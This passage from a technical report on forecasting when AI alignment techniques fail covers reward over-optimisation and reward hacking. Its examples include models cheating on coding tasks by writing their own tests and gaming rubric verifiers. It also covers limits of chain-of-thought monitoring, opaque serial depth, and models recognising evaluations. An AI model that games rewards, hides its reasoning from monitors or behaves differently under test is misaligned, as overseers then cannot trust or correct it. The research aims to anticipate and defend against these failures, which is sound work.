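Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They treat optimisation as picking the best of many answers whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution, with noisy comparisons as the only guide. They prove that the expected gain can be at most

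$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of gold reward, $K$ the KL divergence allowed, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the chance that an answer in the data is relevant to a new question. While $K$ is the smaller term, the gain can grow with $\sqrt{K}$, which is how Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve begins. Beyond that, more optimisation can't help without more data.

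The amount of optimisation worth doing therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data. With ten times as many comparisons, it is worth optimising by about 1.2 to 2.3 more nats, depending on whether the true value is closer to the paper's lower or upper bound. If the best achievable gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises that gain by only about 25%.

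To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. But $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the experiment barely distinguishes the two logarithmic formulas. The pattern held when random noise reversed a third of the labels, though human raters' errors are less random.

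These results have three limitations for forecasting. The researchers collected 300 comparisons per question and increased the total by adding questions, so the benefit may come from the variety of questions rather than the number of comparisons. They also only selected or reweighted answers from one fixed language model, without training it. The theory gives an upper bound on the gain but not the rate of decline after the peak, so developers still have to measure $\beta$.

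Developers can also collect fresh ratings during training. Gao and colleagues calculate the effect for $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, assuming that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and that the distances covered in each round add up. The gold reward then increases by $\beta d\log k$, which puts the peak $k$ times as far from the start. They expect this to fail beyond some number of rounds. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), fresh feedback corrected a reward model that had learned only numerical scores, but the language model over-optimised each corrected version within 200 steps. A reward model that had also learned from written feedback was considerably more robust.

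The popular KL penalty may work no better than stopping training early. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the penalty made training settle at a shorter distance but did not improve the gold reward at any given distance. They warn that this result could depend on their settings. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states instead that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given distance. A developer can find out which is true of a particular system by plotting gold reward against distance with and without the penalty.

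### Whether larger models peak sooner

Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that both reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, though one would expect the larger model to find the reward model's errors faster. The larger model started from a better position and gained less, but the gap between its learned and gold rewards was nearly the same as the smaller one's.

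That evidence gives no reason to expect over-optimisation to make RLHF fail sooner on larger models. But it comes from only two models from one family, one five times the size of the other. Gao and colleagues also advise caution in extrapolating from their results, because a more capable system might deliberately manipulate the reward model, which their models were too weak to do.

A more recent result, from *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), points the other way. The reward model in this paper is a language model that writes out its verdict. When the reward model reasoned before giving its verdict, a language model with 8 billion parameters peaked at around step 130 of training, one with 4 billion at around step 320, and two smaller ones near the end of the run. The largest model also reached the highest peak. When the reward model gave only a verdict, larger models did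 better throughout.

This doesn't flatly contradict the earlier finding, because one experiment measured the peak in training steps and the other in KL divergence. The 8-billion-parameter model may have moved further with each step, although in Gao and colleagues' runs the larger model moved less per step. Either way, an earlier peak in steps is a practical problem, since a training schedule that suits a 4-billion-parameter model could take its larger successor well past the peak.

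Smaller models can also be more vulnerable to over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods such as direct preference optimisation, which train the language model on raters' choices without a separate reward model. The researchers trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise posts, and used GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. Quality again rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point. When the models were allowed to move far, most did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model over-optimised almost at once, while the largest hardly over-optimised with one of the three training methods.

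This is probably because the language model is its own reward model in these methods, so making it larger also improves the learned reward. The result therefore resembles Gao and colleagues' finding about larger reward models more than their finding about larger language models. The smaller models also relied more on length as a sign of quality, though correcting for length didn't stop the decline.

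Rafailov and colleagues found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted their curves well, but a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. The two formulas differ beyond the peak. The whole gain is gone at twice the peak distance under the quadratic and at 2.7 times under the reinforcement learning formula, so a developer who wants to predict that point needs measurements from well past the peak.

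### Gradual declines and sudden drops

In 2022, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents on flawed rewards and varied the agents' capability by changing model size, how finely the agents could choose their actions, the noise in their observations, and training time. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. In some cases the true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold, because the agent had begun to behave in a qualitatively different way.

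Gao and colleagues mostly varied optimisation pressure, whereas Pan and colleagues varied capability. But training time, one of Pan's four measures of capability, is also a form of optimisation pressure, so an agent could cross the threshold by training for longer.

A gradual decline seems likely when the reward model has many small errors that the language model can already exploit a little. For example, any chatbot can write a slightly longer or more confident answer, and training only has to make such answers more common. A sudden drop is more likely when the reward model has one large loophole that takes skill to find. Suppose an agent makes a million attempts during training. If it would exploit the loophole only once in a billion attempts, training will almost certainly never reward the exploit. A more capable agent that exploits it once in 100,000 attempts will succeed about ten times,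 and training can then make the exploit routine, which peaks measured on the weaker agent would not predict.

The developer can look for such loopholes before training by drawing many thousands of answers from the new model and asking specialists whether any of those with the highest learned reward are bad. Finding an exploit this way shows that training could amplify it, but not how soon. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that a model that exploits a loophole more often before training doesn't necessarily reach the point where exploits dominate sooner.

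Deng and colleagues forecast that point with a simulator. The models in their experiment solved programming problems and could earn full reward by cheating, for example by writing their own test function. For each problem, the simulator tracks the probabilities that the model solves it, cheats or fails, and estimates from real runs how rewarding one outcome changes all three. The researchers fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then predicted when a 4-billion-parameter model would cheat in at least half of its attempts under eight training plans.

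The typical error was 11%, compared with 24% for an estimate from five real runs of the larger model under the same plan. Plans with more attempts per problem tended to reach the point sooner, as did a plan that began with easy problems. The researchers chose four problem orders with the simulator's help, and these delayed the point by 97% on average.

This is a forecast from a smaller model to a larger one, which is what a developer needs. But the larger model must already exist, because the simulator starts from a sample of that model's untrained behaviour. Both models also trained on the same problems, with loopholes the researchers knew about and could detect. A developer could use the method to predict when a known exploit will take over, but not to predict that a new model will discover one nobody has thought of.

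Greater capability can also make reward hacking, the exploitation of such loopholes, less common. In *SpecBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on long tasks, more capable models hacked less. But the gap that measures hacking, taken at the 90th percentile of runs, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program length, with a lot of scatter. Developers tend to give more capable models longer tasks, so the two effects may partly cancel out, and a forecast should state the task length.

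### Peaks in recent training runs

Over-optimisation also occurs at scales far beyond the early experiments. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a case in a reasoning model with 660 billion parameters. When DeepSeek trained against a learned reward for helpfulness, the model exploited the reward model's biases and performed worse on tasks that need complex reasoning.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions. Another language model, the verifier, determined the reward by checking each answer against a list of criteria. They trained the same model once with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, gpt-oss-120B. With the weak verifier, the model's score on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training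 reward kept rising. With the stronger verifier, the benchmark score was still rising at the end of training.

The researchers used three frontier models, which applied the same criteria, as a gold standard. During training with the weak verifier, the share of newly credited criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65%. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters started at about the same share and showed a similar rise. This supports the view that reward quality matters more than language model size, at least within one model family.

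Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to estimate the peak without a gold standard. They had the model write answers with the criteria in the prompt, then compared how probable those answers were with and without the criteria. The two probabilities move closer together as the model learns to meet the criteria without being shown them. In all four of their runs, two on medicine and two on science, the probabilities were closest within 100 steps of the gold peak. With the weak verifiers, the training reward was highest at or near the end of the run, so a developer couldn't tell from it that the model had stopped improving. Four runs on one model are a small sample, but the check takes little enough compute to repeat on every model a developer trains.

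A gold standard can have the same flaw as the reward. Even after training with the strong verifier, judges who used the training criteria preferred the trained model, but judges who compared whole answers preferred the model from before training. The answers had become more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A developer who measured gold reward with the same criteria would have seen no peak. In the medical example, the specialists should therefore judge each answer as a whole, without the list of criteria used in training.

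## Tracking abilities that would defeat a technique

Specialists who judge whole answers can catch over-optimisation because the answers get worse. Other failures leave the specialists' scores unchanged, so developers have no decline to extrapolate. Developers can instead track an ability that the technique assumes the model lacks.

A maths teacher who asks pupils to show their working relies on them being unable to do the sums in their heads. Once they can, the written working may look the same but no longer be how they reached the answer. The teacher can anticipate this by occasionally taking away the paper and recording the longest sum the class can still do.

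To predict when a technique will break, a developer can name the ability that would defeat it, measure that ability in the same way on several generations of models, choose the level at which the technique would stop being reliable, and estimate when models will reach that level. If $u(c)$ is the ability of models of capability $c$, and $u^*$ is the chosen level, the breaking point is the lowest $c$ at which $u(c) \ge u^*$.

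The method would suit auditing, which relies on models being unable to recognise tests, but chain-of-thought monitoring is a clearer example. A person or another model monitors the reasoning that a model writes out, on the assumption that long, dangerous reasoning has to appear in the text.

### Why models write out long reasoning

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) explains why the assumption is reasonable for transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. To choose each token, it passes information through a fixed stack of layers. Information in a late layer can get back to an early one only through the token the model writes, which becomes part of the input for the next pass. A single pass can include a vast number of calculations in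 parallel, but only a limited number in sequence. If a task needs a longer sequence than that, some of the reasoning has to go through the text.

The researchers call the length of the longest sequence of calculations between readable steps the opaque serial depth. They put it at no more than 4,490 for the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion, so the upper limit grows only about 2.6 times while the parameter count grows 27 times. Each calculation is as simple as adding two numbers, so these figures don't show how hard a problem the model can solve without writing out its steps, which a developer has to measure separately.

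### The no-CoT time horizon

Gould, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Think Fast*, measured it for 14 models on 43 benchmarks. They estimated each model's no-CoT time horizon, which is the human working time of tasks that the model completes half the time without writing out any chain of thought. METR's ordinary time horizon lets models reason in writing. For both, a logistic curve can describe how success falls with task length:

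$$P = \frac{1}{1+(\ell/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $P$ is the chance of success, $\ell$ is the time the task takes a person, $h$ is the horizon, or the value of $\ell$ at which $P$ is one half, and $\beta$ is how steeply $P$ falls as $\ell$ increases. The slope of the logarithm of $h$ plotted against the models' release dates gives the horizon's doubling time.

GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had a no-CoT horizon of about 3 minutes. The horizon had been doubling every 373 days, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days.

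Suppose a developer decides that monitoring will stop being reliable when this horizon reaches 25 minutes. Growth from 3 to 25 minutes takes $\log_2(25/3) \approx 3.1$ doublings. At 373 days each, the horizon would reach 25 minutes in a little over three years, in mid-2029. The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds and for both ends of the interval.

| Threshold | Doublings | Fast (167 days) | Central (373 days) | Slow (691 days) |
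|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1.7 | Early 2027 | Early 2028 | Mid-2029 |
| 25 minutes | 3.1 | September 2027 | Mid-2029 | Early 2032 |
| 60 minutes | 4.3 | Spring 2028 | Autumn 2030 | Mid-2034 |

The projected dates for reaching 25 minutes span more than four years, and that range covers only the uncertainty about the growth rate, not any error in the 3-minute starting figure or the chance that the trend will change.

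Projecting from the researchers' fitted trend could give a different date, because the trend line might not pass through GPT-5.5's own result. For example, if the line were at 2.5 minutes in April 2026, the central date would be about three months later.

### Why 25 minutes is a judgement

No experiment has shown that monitoring fails at 25 minutes. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) argues that the most worrying misbehaviour, such as behaving well in training to gain power later, seems to take a lot of serial thought, because the model would have to develop a strategy and revise it. But the paper doesn't estimate how many minutes of human thought that is. Doubling the 25-minute threshold moves the central date by about a year.

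A developer could make the threshold less arbitrary by listing the kinds of misbehaviour that monitoring has to catch, then timing people on harmless tasks that need similar reasoning. If the shortest task takes 10 minutes, the threshold should be 10 minutes.

The 50% success rate is also a choice. If $\beta$ is 1, an invented value, a model with a 3-minute horizon completes 25-minute tasks about 11% of the time. That would make it a poor assistant, but a model that attempts thousands of tasks a day could do serious damage by succeeding at one in nine. The developer may therefore want a horizon for 10% success instead.

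### Larger models and their written steps

*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) found that larger models depend more on what they write when a task needs written steps, although a growing no-CoT horizon might suggest the opposite. Xin had open models with up to 14 billion parameters track four letters through a series of swaps between four boxes, writing down where every letter was after each swap. Xin then replaced one of these written states with a wrong one and let the model continue. If the model relied on its written steps, its final answer should follow from the wrong state.

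In the Qwen3 family, the answer followed the wrong state 16 to 18% of the time for the smallest models and 97 to 100% for the largest. Small models often lose track of the letters anyway, which explains part of the difference. But when Xin counted only problems on which the model's own steps had been correct up to that point, the rate still rose with model size, from about 40% to nearly 100%.

Capability predicted the results better than size did. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion wrote correct steps about equally often, and both followed the wrong state 85% of the time. A developer repeating this experiment should therefore plot reliance against capability, not parameter count.

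Xin also asked the models to answer without writing any steps. With four or more swaps, the capable models did no better than chance, which is 1 in 24. With two swaps, accuracy rose from 9% for the smallest instruction-trained Qwen3 model to 58% for the largest. The largest model's no-CoT horizon on this puzzle is therefore between two and four swaps.

Lanham and colleagues (2023) found that larger models often depended less on their written reasoning. This may be partly because they could already do the tasks without it. When a task does require writing, more capable models use the steps more consistently. Both trends can hold at once, so the important measure for monitoring is how long a task has to be before the model needs to write.

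Xin's evidence can't show where that boundary is for frontier models. The models were small, the experiment used one kind of puzzle, and Xin switched off Qwen3's longer reasoning mode. Even when a model's answer follows the wrong state, the model may also be running some parallel calculation internally.

### OpenAI's measurements of monitorability

Developers can also directly measure how much a monitor learns from a model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In some, the researchers add a hint to a question and check whether a monitor can tell that the hint changed the answer. In others, the monitor must identify the steps the model took to solve a problem, or predict whether the model cheated on a programming task.

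Monitors did far better when they could read the chain of thought than when they saw only actions and final outputs. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor. Apart from a rise near the start, monitorability changed little over two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, but OpenAI warned that much larger runs might reduce it.

The researchers then trained a family of models across a hundredfold range of pretraining compute. A small model that reasoned for longer could often nearly match a large model that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. Choosing the small model requires more computing and slightly reduces capability, a tradeoff OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". The researchers trained each size only once, and one model was well off the trend, so the effect of size is uncertain.

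Nine months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a fall in monitorability. A monitor given only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most reasoning lengths. A monitor given both the chain of thought and Astra's actions also did worse, but one given only the actions did better.

Most of the fall occurred because Astra wrote shorter reasoning that left out what the monitor needed, and sometimes wrote almost nothing. When OpenAI compared the two models at equal, longer lengths, the gap mostly closed but remained in two environments. At medium reasoning effort, where Astra wrote much less than Sol, Astra scored lower in almost every environment.

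OpenAI concluded that Astra was less likely to write out its reasoning and also had less need to. When the researchers prevented it from reasoning in writing, it could do far more tasks than earlier models, including ones that required an immediate numerical answer. OpenAI also cites evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, which suggest that the time horizon without chain-of-thought reasoning may have risen about tenfold.

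### What a tenfold rise does to the forecast

If the horizon rose tenfold from GPT-5.5's 3 minutes, Astra's is about 30 minutes. It would have passed the 25-minute threshold in September 2026, almost three years before the central forecast and a year before the fast one. The central trend implies growth of about 1.3 times over the four to five months between the two releases, and the fast end of the interval implies less than 2 times.

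The Institute's figure may not be comparable with Gould and colleagues' measurements, because the Institute may have used different tasks and a different earlier model for comparison. But even a fourfold rise would put Astra at 12 minutes and bring the central date forward to autumn 2027. A developer shouldn't plan around mid-2029 until someone has tested Astra on the original benchmarks.

It isn't clear why Astra improved so much, but one possible cause is its architecture. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, which runs information through some of the same layers several times before writing a token. If a model repeats all its layers three times, its opaque serial depth triples. Several safety experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking looping further.

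OpenAI's Pachocki has said that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, which may have been shallower than GPT-4.

That would be a large jump by past standards. In open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters in use for each token. If that number grows with the square root of training compute, and compute grows fivefold a year, depth grows by

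$$5^{1/8} \approx 1.22$$

times a year. At that rate, depth takes about three and a half years to double, and a looped model could make the same gain in one generation.

The no-CoT horizon, by contrast, had been nearly doubling every year. Either a little extra depth allows much longer tasks, or models have been getting better at using the depth they have. Either way, a developer can't infer the horizon from the depth.

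Depth is still useful as a warning, because a developer can calculate it from a planned model's design before training. If the planned model is much deeper than earlier ones, their trend in the horizon is a poor guide to its own. For example, some experimental models feed their internal state back into the first layer instead of writing a token, and after 1,000 such steps the depth is 1,000 times that of a single pass.

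The calculation depends on what one counts as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that drafts many tokens at once and revises them over several rounds. The model's depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model if people can't interpret what passes between rounds, and 1.1 times if they can.

Some increases in depth are also harmless. Sheffield and colleagues count about 12,200 steps added by simple rescaling operations in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but each operation handles only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it can't do dangerous reasoning. A developer should find out where the extra depth comes from before treating it as a warning.

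### From ability to failure

Monitoring may still work after a model passes the threshold. A model that can do 25 minutes of reasoning without writing may still write it out, because it learned to reason from human text or because writing makes success more likely. Since this kind of failure requires the ability, the forecast gives the earliest date at which monitoring could fail in this way, if the threshold and the measurements are right. The actual failure may come much later.

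The measurements probably underestimate what models can do, because better instructions might have improved the results. Sheffield and colleagues point out that models may not try hard to find an answer when the tester forbids written reasoning. If every model's true horizon were twice the measured one, the central estimate for when the horizon reaches 25 minutes would move from mid-2029 to mid-2028.

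Testers can try to draw out more of a model's ability by training it on tasks like those in the test, but heavy training may teach it new abilities. The result is then too high for the model as released, though it may be a fair estimate of what further training could produce. A developer should report results with and without this training, and use the same procedure for every model so that an improvement in the testing method doesn't look like faster progress.

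Monitoring can also fail while the no-CoT horizon is still short. In one of OpenAI's health evaluations, the researchers added information to the prompt that changed Astra's answers, but in its reasoning Astra justified them on grounds that looked independent of that information. A monitor reading that reasoning would struggle to tell what had influenced the answer. Producing such a justification doesn't require 25 minutes of unwritten reasoning, so a forecast based on the horizon would not have predicted this failure.

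A developer should measure both monitorability and the no-CoT horizon of each new model. If the horizon rises while monitorability stays the same, the model is probably still writing out reasoning that it could do without. Monitoring still works in that case, but the next round of training could stop the model from writing out this reasoning without making it any more capable.

The developer also needs to decide in advance how far monitorability may fall. OpenAI writes in the Astra card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that alignment generalises. The card doesn't specify the limit, so outsiders can't forecast when a model will cross it or check whether one already has.

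## Fitting, extrapolating and backtesting the curve

A developer who measures raters' accuracy, a judge's gain from debate or a no-CoT horizon usually gets a handful of points, one per model. The breaking point tends to lie beyond the strongest model measured, so the estimate of where it lies depends on the curve the developer fits to the points, and several curves may fit equally well.

Suppose the developer in the medical example tests lay raters on answers from five models, with 5,000 pairs per model. Each result then has a standard error of just under half a point. The table shows invented results and two curves fitted to them.

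| ECI | Raters' accuracy (%) | Straight line | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 92 | 92.2 | 91.8 |
| 135 | 91 | 90.7 | 90.8 |
| 140 | 89 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| 145 | 88 | 87.7 | 87.9 |
| 150 | 86 | 86.2 | 85.9 |
| 160 | not measured | 83.2 | 80.8 |
| 170 | not measured | 80.2 | 74.5 |

The S-curve is

$$q(c) = 50 + \frac{45}{1+e^{(c-173)/16.7}}.$$

A straight line and an S-curve that falls from 95% towards 50%, the level of chance, both pass within about half a percentage point of every measurement. But the line reaches the 75% threshold at an ECI of 187, and the S-curve reaches it at 169. If the frontier advances 14 ECI points a year, those breaking points are about 15 months apart. An S-curve that levels off at 80% fits almost as well and never reaches the threshold.

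### From points to a range of breaking points

The developer should first plot every model, labelled by family, including any that don't fit the pattern, because a dip in one family is easy to miss in a fitted slope. The developer should then fit several curve shapes that make sense for the quantity. For example, accuracy on two-option questions shouldn't settle below 50%, so a falling straight line must eventually be wrong, though it may still fit well until accuracy reaches 75%.

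A curve with extra parameters can always fit at least as well as the simpler curve it extends, so the comparison has to penalise them. One common rule is the Akaike information criterion:

$$\text{AIC} = \sum_i \frac{(y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2} + 2k$$

Here $y_i$ is a measurement, $\hat{y}_i$ the fitted value, $\sigma_i$ the standard error and $k$ the number of fitted parameters. A lower score is better. The line has two parameters, and so does the S-curve if the developer fixes its two ends beforehand. The line scores 5.6 and this S-curve scores 5.9, which is too close to choose between them. An S-curve with fitted ends has four parameters and would score at least 8 even if it passed through every point. The penalty for extra parameters therefore counts against the most flexible curve, but the developer can't use the score to tell which of the two simpler curves holds beyond 150.

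Resampling shows how much each breaking point could vary by chance. The developer draws 5,000 pairs at random from the original 5,000, allowing repeats, refits the curve and records where it crosses 75%. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 90% of the crossings would run from about 181 to 196 for the line and from about 165 to 174 for the S-curve. Each range assumes that its curve has the right shape, and neither includes the other curve's breaking point. The interval on the no-CoT horizon's doubling time similarly assumes that growth stays exponential.

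The developer should resample the models too. With only five, the simplest method is to leave out one at a time, which moves the line's predicted breaking point between 185 and 191. The developer should then report a range from 165 to 196 and note that accuracy might also level off above the threshold. With 500 pairs per model instead of 5,000, the line alone would give a range of about 172 to 232.

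Resampling should keep correlated results together. If all five models answered the same questions, the developer resamples whole questions, keeping the five answers to each one together, because a question that is hard to judge for one model is probably hard to judge for the others. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, ran 1,500 automated audits of each version of a model, 100 for each of 15 kinds of misbehaviour. When they resampled whole kinds of misbehaviour instead of single audits, their intervals became 2.6 to 3.3 times wider, and every version's apparent difference from the original model was then compatible with zero.

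### Hiding the strongest models

A good fit to known results is weak evidence about unknown ones, so the developer should also run a backtest. In the invented data, a line fitted to the three weakest models predicts 87.7% and 86.2% for the two strongest, and an S-curve predicts 86.7% and 83.7%. The measurements were 88% and 86%, so the line did better. But this is only slight evidence for the line, because the S-curve missed the strongest model's result by 2.3 points, and a forecast made from three models has a standard error of about two points there.

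The backtest also reaches only 10 ECI points beyond the last model in the fit, while the two breaking points lie 19 and 37 points beyond the strongest model. Errors usually grow with distance, so if the developer has enough models, it is worth hiding one, then two, then three, and plotting the error against how far ahead each forecast reached.

Every backtest needs a naive forecast for comparison, such as "the next model will score the same as the average so far". If the real target will differ in kind from the models in the backtest, at least one held-out model should differ from the others in kind too. For example, a weak-to-strong method that had worked on a small student produced no measurable gain on Claude Sonnet 4, and a backtest on small students alone would not have revealed this. The developer also has to choose the curve before looking at the held-out results, because otherwise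 the held-out models become part of the fit.

### A power law for evaluation awareness

Audits can fail once a model has evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use. In September 2025, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues reported in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that this ability grows as a power law of model size, and that developers could use the law to forecast it in larger models.

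They measured it with linear probes. For each layer of a model, they averaged the internal activity on prompts that hint at a test and on prompts that resemble ordinary use, then used the difference between the two averages as a direction. They scored 400 new prompts by how far the model's activity pointed in that direction. The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that hints at a test scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt that resembles ordinary use. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

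The law concerns the distance $y$ between 0.5 and the AUROC of the best layer:

$$y = AN^b,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $A$ and $b$ are constants. This can't hold for ever, because the distance can't exceed 0.5. The paper draws a smoothed trend line but reports no exponent, no interval and no test on models left out of the fit. The researchers tested 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, but they left the Qwen family out of the main analysis, which leaves ten named models. Only one of these, Llama 3.1 70B, has more than 27 billion parameters.

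In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (June 2026), Manek applied the same kind of probe and the same test prompts to 11 models, with more sizes from a single family. In Gemma 2, the AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.660 at 9 billion and 0.586 at 27 billion. In Qwen 2.5, it rose, fell and partly recovered. The last column below shows the forecast from a power law fitted to Manek's three smallest Qwen models.

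| Qwen 2.5 model (billions of parameters) | Measured AUROC | Power-law forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.711 | used in the fit |
| 1.5 | 0.791 | used in the fit |
| 3 | 0.792 | used in the fit |
| 7 | 0.690 | 0.861 |
| 14 | 0.754 | 0.912 |
| 32 | 0.730 | 0.983 |

The power law misses by 0.19 on average, while predicting the average of the three small models, 0.765, misses by 0.04. With 400 prompts, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.025, so the fall at 7 billion is probably real. The difference between the two largest models could easily be chance.

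A falling power law fitted to the two smaller Gemma 2 models would have predicted 0.61 for the largest, close to the measured 0.586. One successful prediction from a two-point fit is weak evidence, but it suggests that a trend might hold within a model family even though trends differ between families. If so, a developer would need data from several model sizes in the family being forecast.

The two studies disagree less about the data than their titles suggest. The only models both tested were from Qwen 2.5, and Chaudhary and colleagues report in an appendix that Qwen didn't follow the rising trend. They excluded it because other research suggested that its training data included some benchmarks. Manek looked for signs that the models had memorised these prompts and found none, though the models could still have learned about AI testing in general. Fitting the law to the other families and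 forecasting Qwen's results would have been a fair backtest, and judging by the appendix, the law would have failed it.

The two studies also use different measures. A probe can separate the prompts well but in reverse, with an AUROC of 0.1, for example. This counts as a distance of 0.4 from chance in the first study, but Manek reports the highest AUROC across layers and would pass over that layer. Some of Gemma's decline could therefore come from the choice of measure. Checking this would require recalculating both sets of results in the same way.

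Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 37 open models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters to classify 500 chat transcripts as tests or real use. The AUROC grew by only about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in size. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, added 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family, about as much as making the model 5 to 270 times larger. A curve against parameter count that mixes tuned and untuned models could therefore have almost any slope, depending on which sizes are tuned.

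The best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. The best score fell to 0.622 on prompts where a test could look like casual chat and a real request could look like a benchmark question, so much of the apparent awareness was recognition of a format. Across models, scores on the transcripts also had no significant correlation with scores from probes. A model's internal activity can thus contain information that the model doesn't use when it answers, and a forecast has to specify whether it concerns that information or the answers. Neither score directly measures what matters for audits, which is whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

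### A backtest with 17 models

Chen and colleagues provide a much larger backtest on a different kind of alignment failure. Fine-tuning a model on data with a narrow flaw, such as business advice that flatters the customer, can make it misbehave more widely. The researchers asked forecasters to predict, before fine-tuning, whether a dataset would increase a specific kind of misbehavior in a specific model. An increase counted only if it was statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless data caused in the same model.

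The benchmark has more than 5,000 such questions about 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. The researchers held out the five most capable models and nine of the datasets, so each of the 426 test questions combined a new, stronger model with new data. The AUROC is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a failure that occurred than to one that didn't.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
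|---|---|
| Frontier models, prompted directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| Open model trained on the benchmark's other questions | 0.68 |
| How often this kind of failure occurred in other runs | 0.71 |
| Frontier models shown weaker models' results on the same data | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| Combined forecaster | 0.80 |

The forecasters given weaker models' results come closest to extrapolating a curve. Without those results, the same three frontier models scored 0.57 to 0.64, so behaviour carries over from weaker models to stronger ones. Most of the gain came from the first weaker model, and adding more than about seven brought no further gain. But even with the results, the forecasters scored only slightly above the 0.71 of a forecast based solely on how common each kind of failure is. A developer should always include such a base-rate forecast in a backtest.

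The combined forecaster, which scored 0.801, used no results from the dataset in question. An AI agent read the data and reported any harmful patterns, and a second model rated how strongly they pushed towards each kind of failure. A logistic regression then combined these ratings with the base rate and the target model's existing tendency to fail.

This simple formula, a logistic regression, did better than more flexible methods, but only on the stronger models. The researchers had chosen it by leaving out each of the 12 weaker models in turn, without looking at the stronger ones. On new datasets with the weaker models, the flexible methods reached an AUROC of up to 0.95, compared with 0.92 for the logistic regression. On the hidden strong models, they scored 0.74 to 0.77, compared with 0.79 for the logistic regression. A developer who compares curves only within the measured range may therefore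 pick one that extrapolates badly.

The score also depended on which models and datasets the researchers hid. It ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 over 200 random choices, so a single backtest can overstate or understate how well a method works. The failures came from multiple-choice questions rather than open conversations, and all the fine-tuning used about 1,000 examples.

Chen and colleagues describe their system as mostly an estimator of how hazardous a dataset is, with a weak correction for the model. A developer can use it to identify a hazardous dataset, but it doesn't estimate the capability level at which a safe dataset would become dangerous.

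### Trends that reverse, bend or jump

All these methods assume that the future part of the curve resembles the measured part, but it may not. In inverse scaling, larger models do worse. TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions, is an early example, and the Inverse Scaling Prize collected others. *Emergent inabilities?* (2023) warns that such declines are often unpredictable and that some may remain undiscovered. Some declines later reversed in still larger models, making the curve U-shaped. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still lists both patterns among the obstacles to forecasting. Whether an alignment technique's score is rising or falling therefore doesn't prove whether the technique will break.

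Caballero and colleagues (2023) proposed a formula for curves that bend, the broken neural scaling law. With one bend it is

$$y = a + b\,x^{-c_0}\left(1+\left(\frac{x}{d}\right)^{1/f}\right)^{-c_1 f},$$

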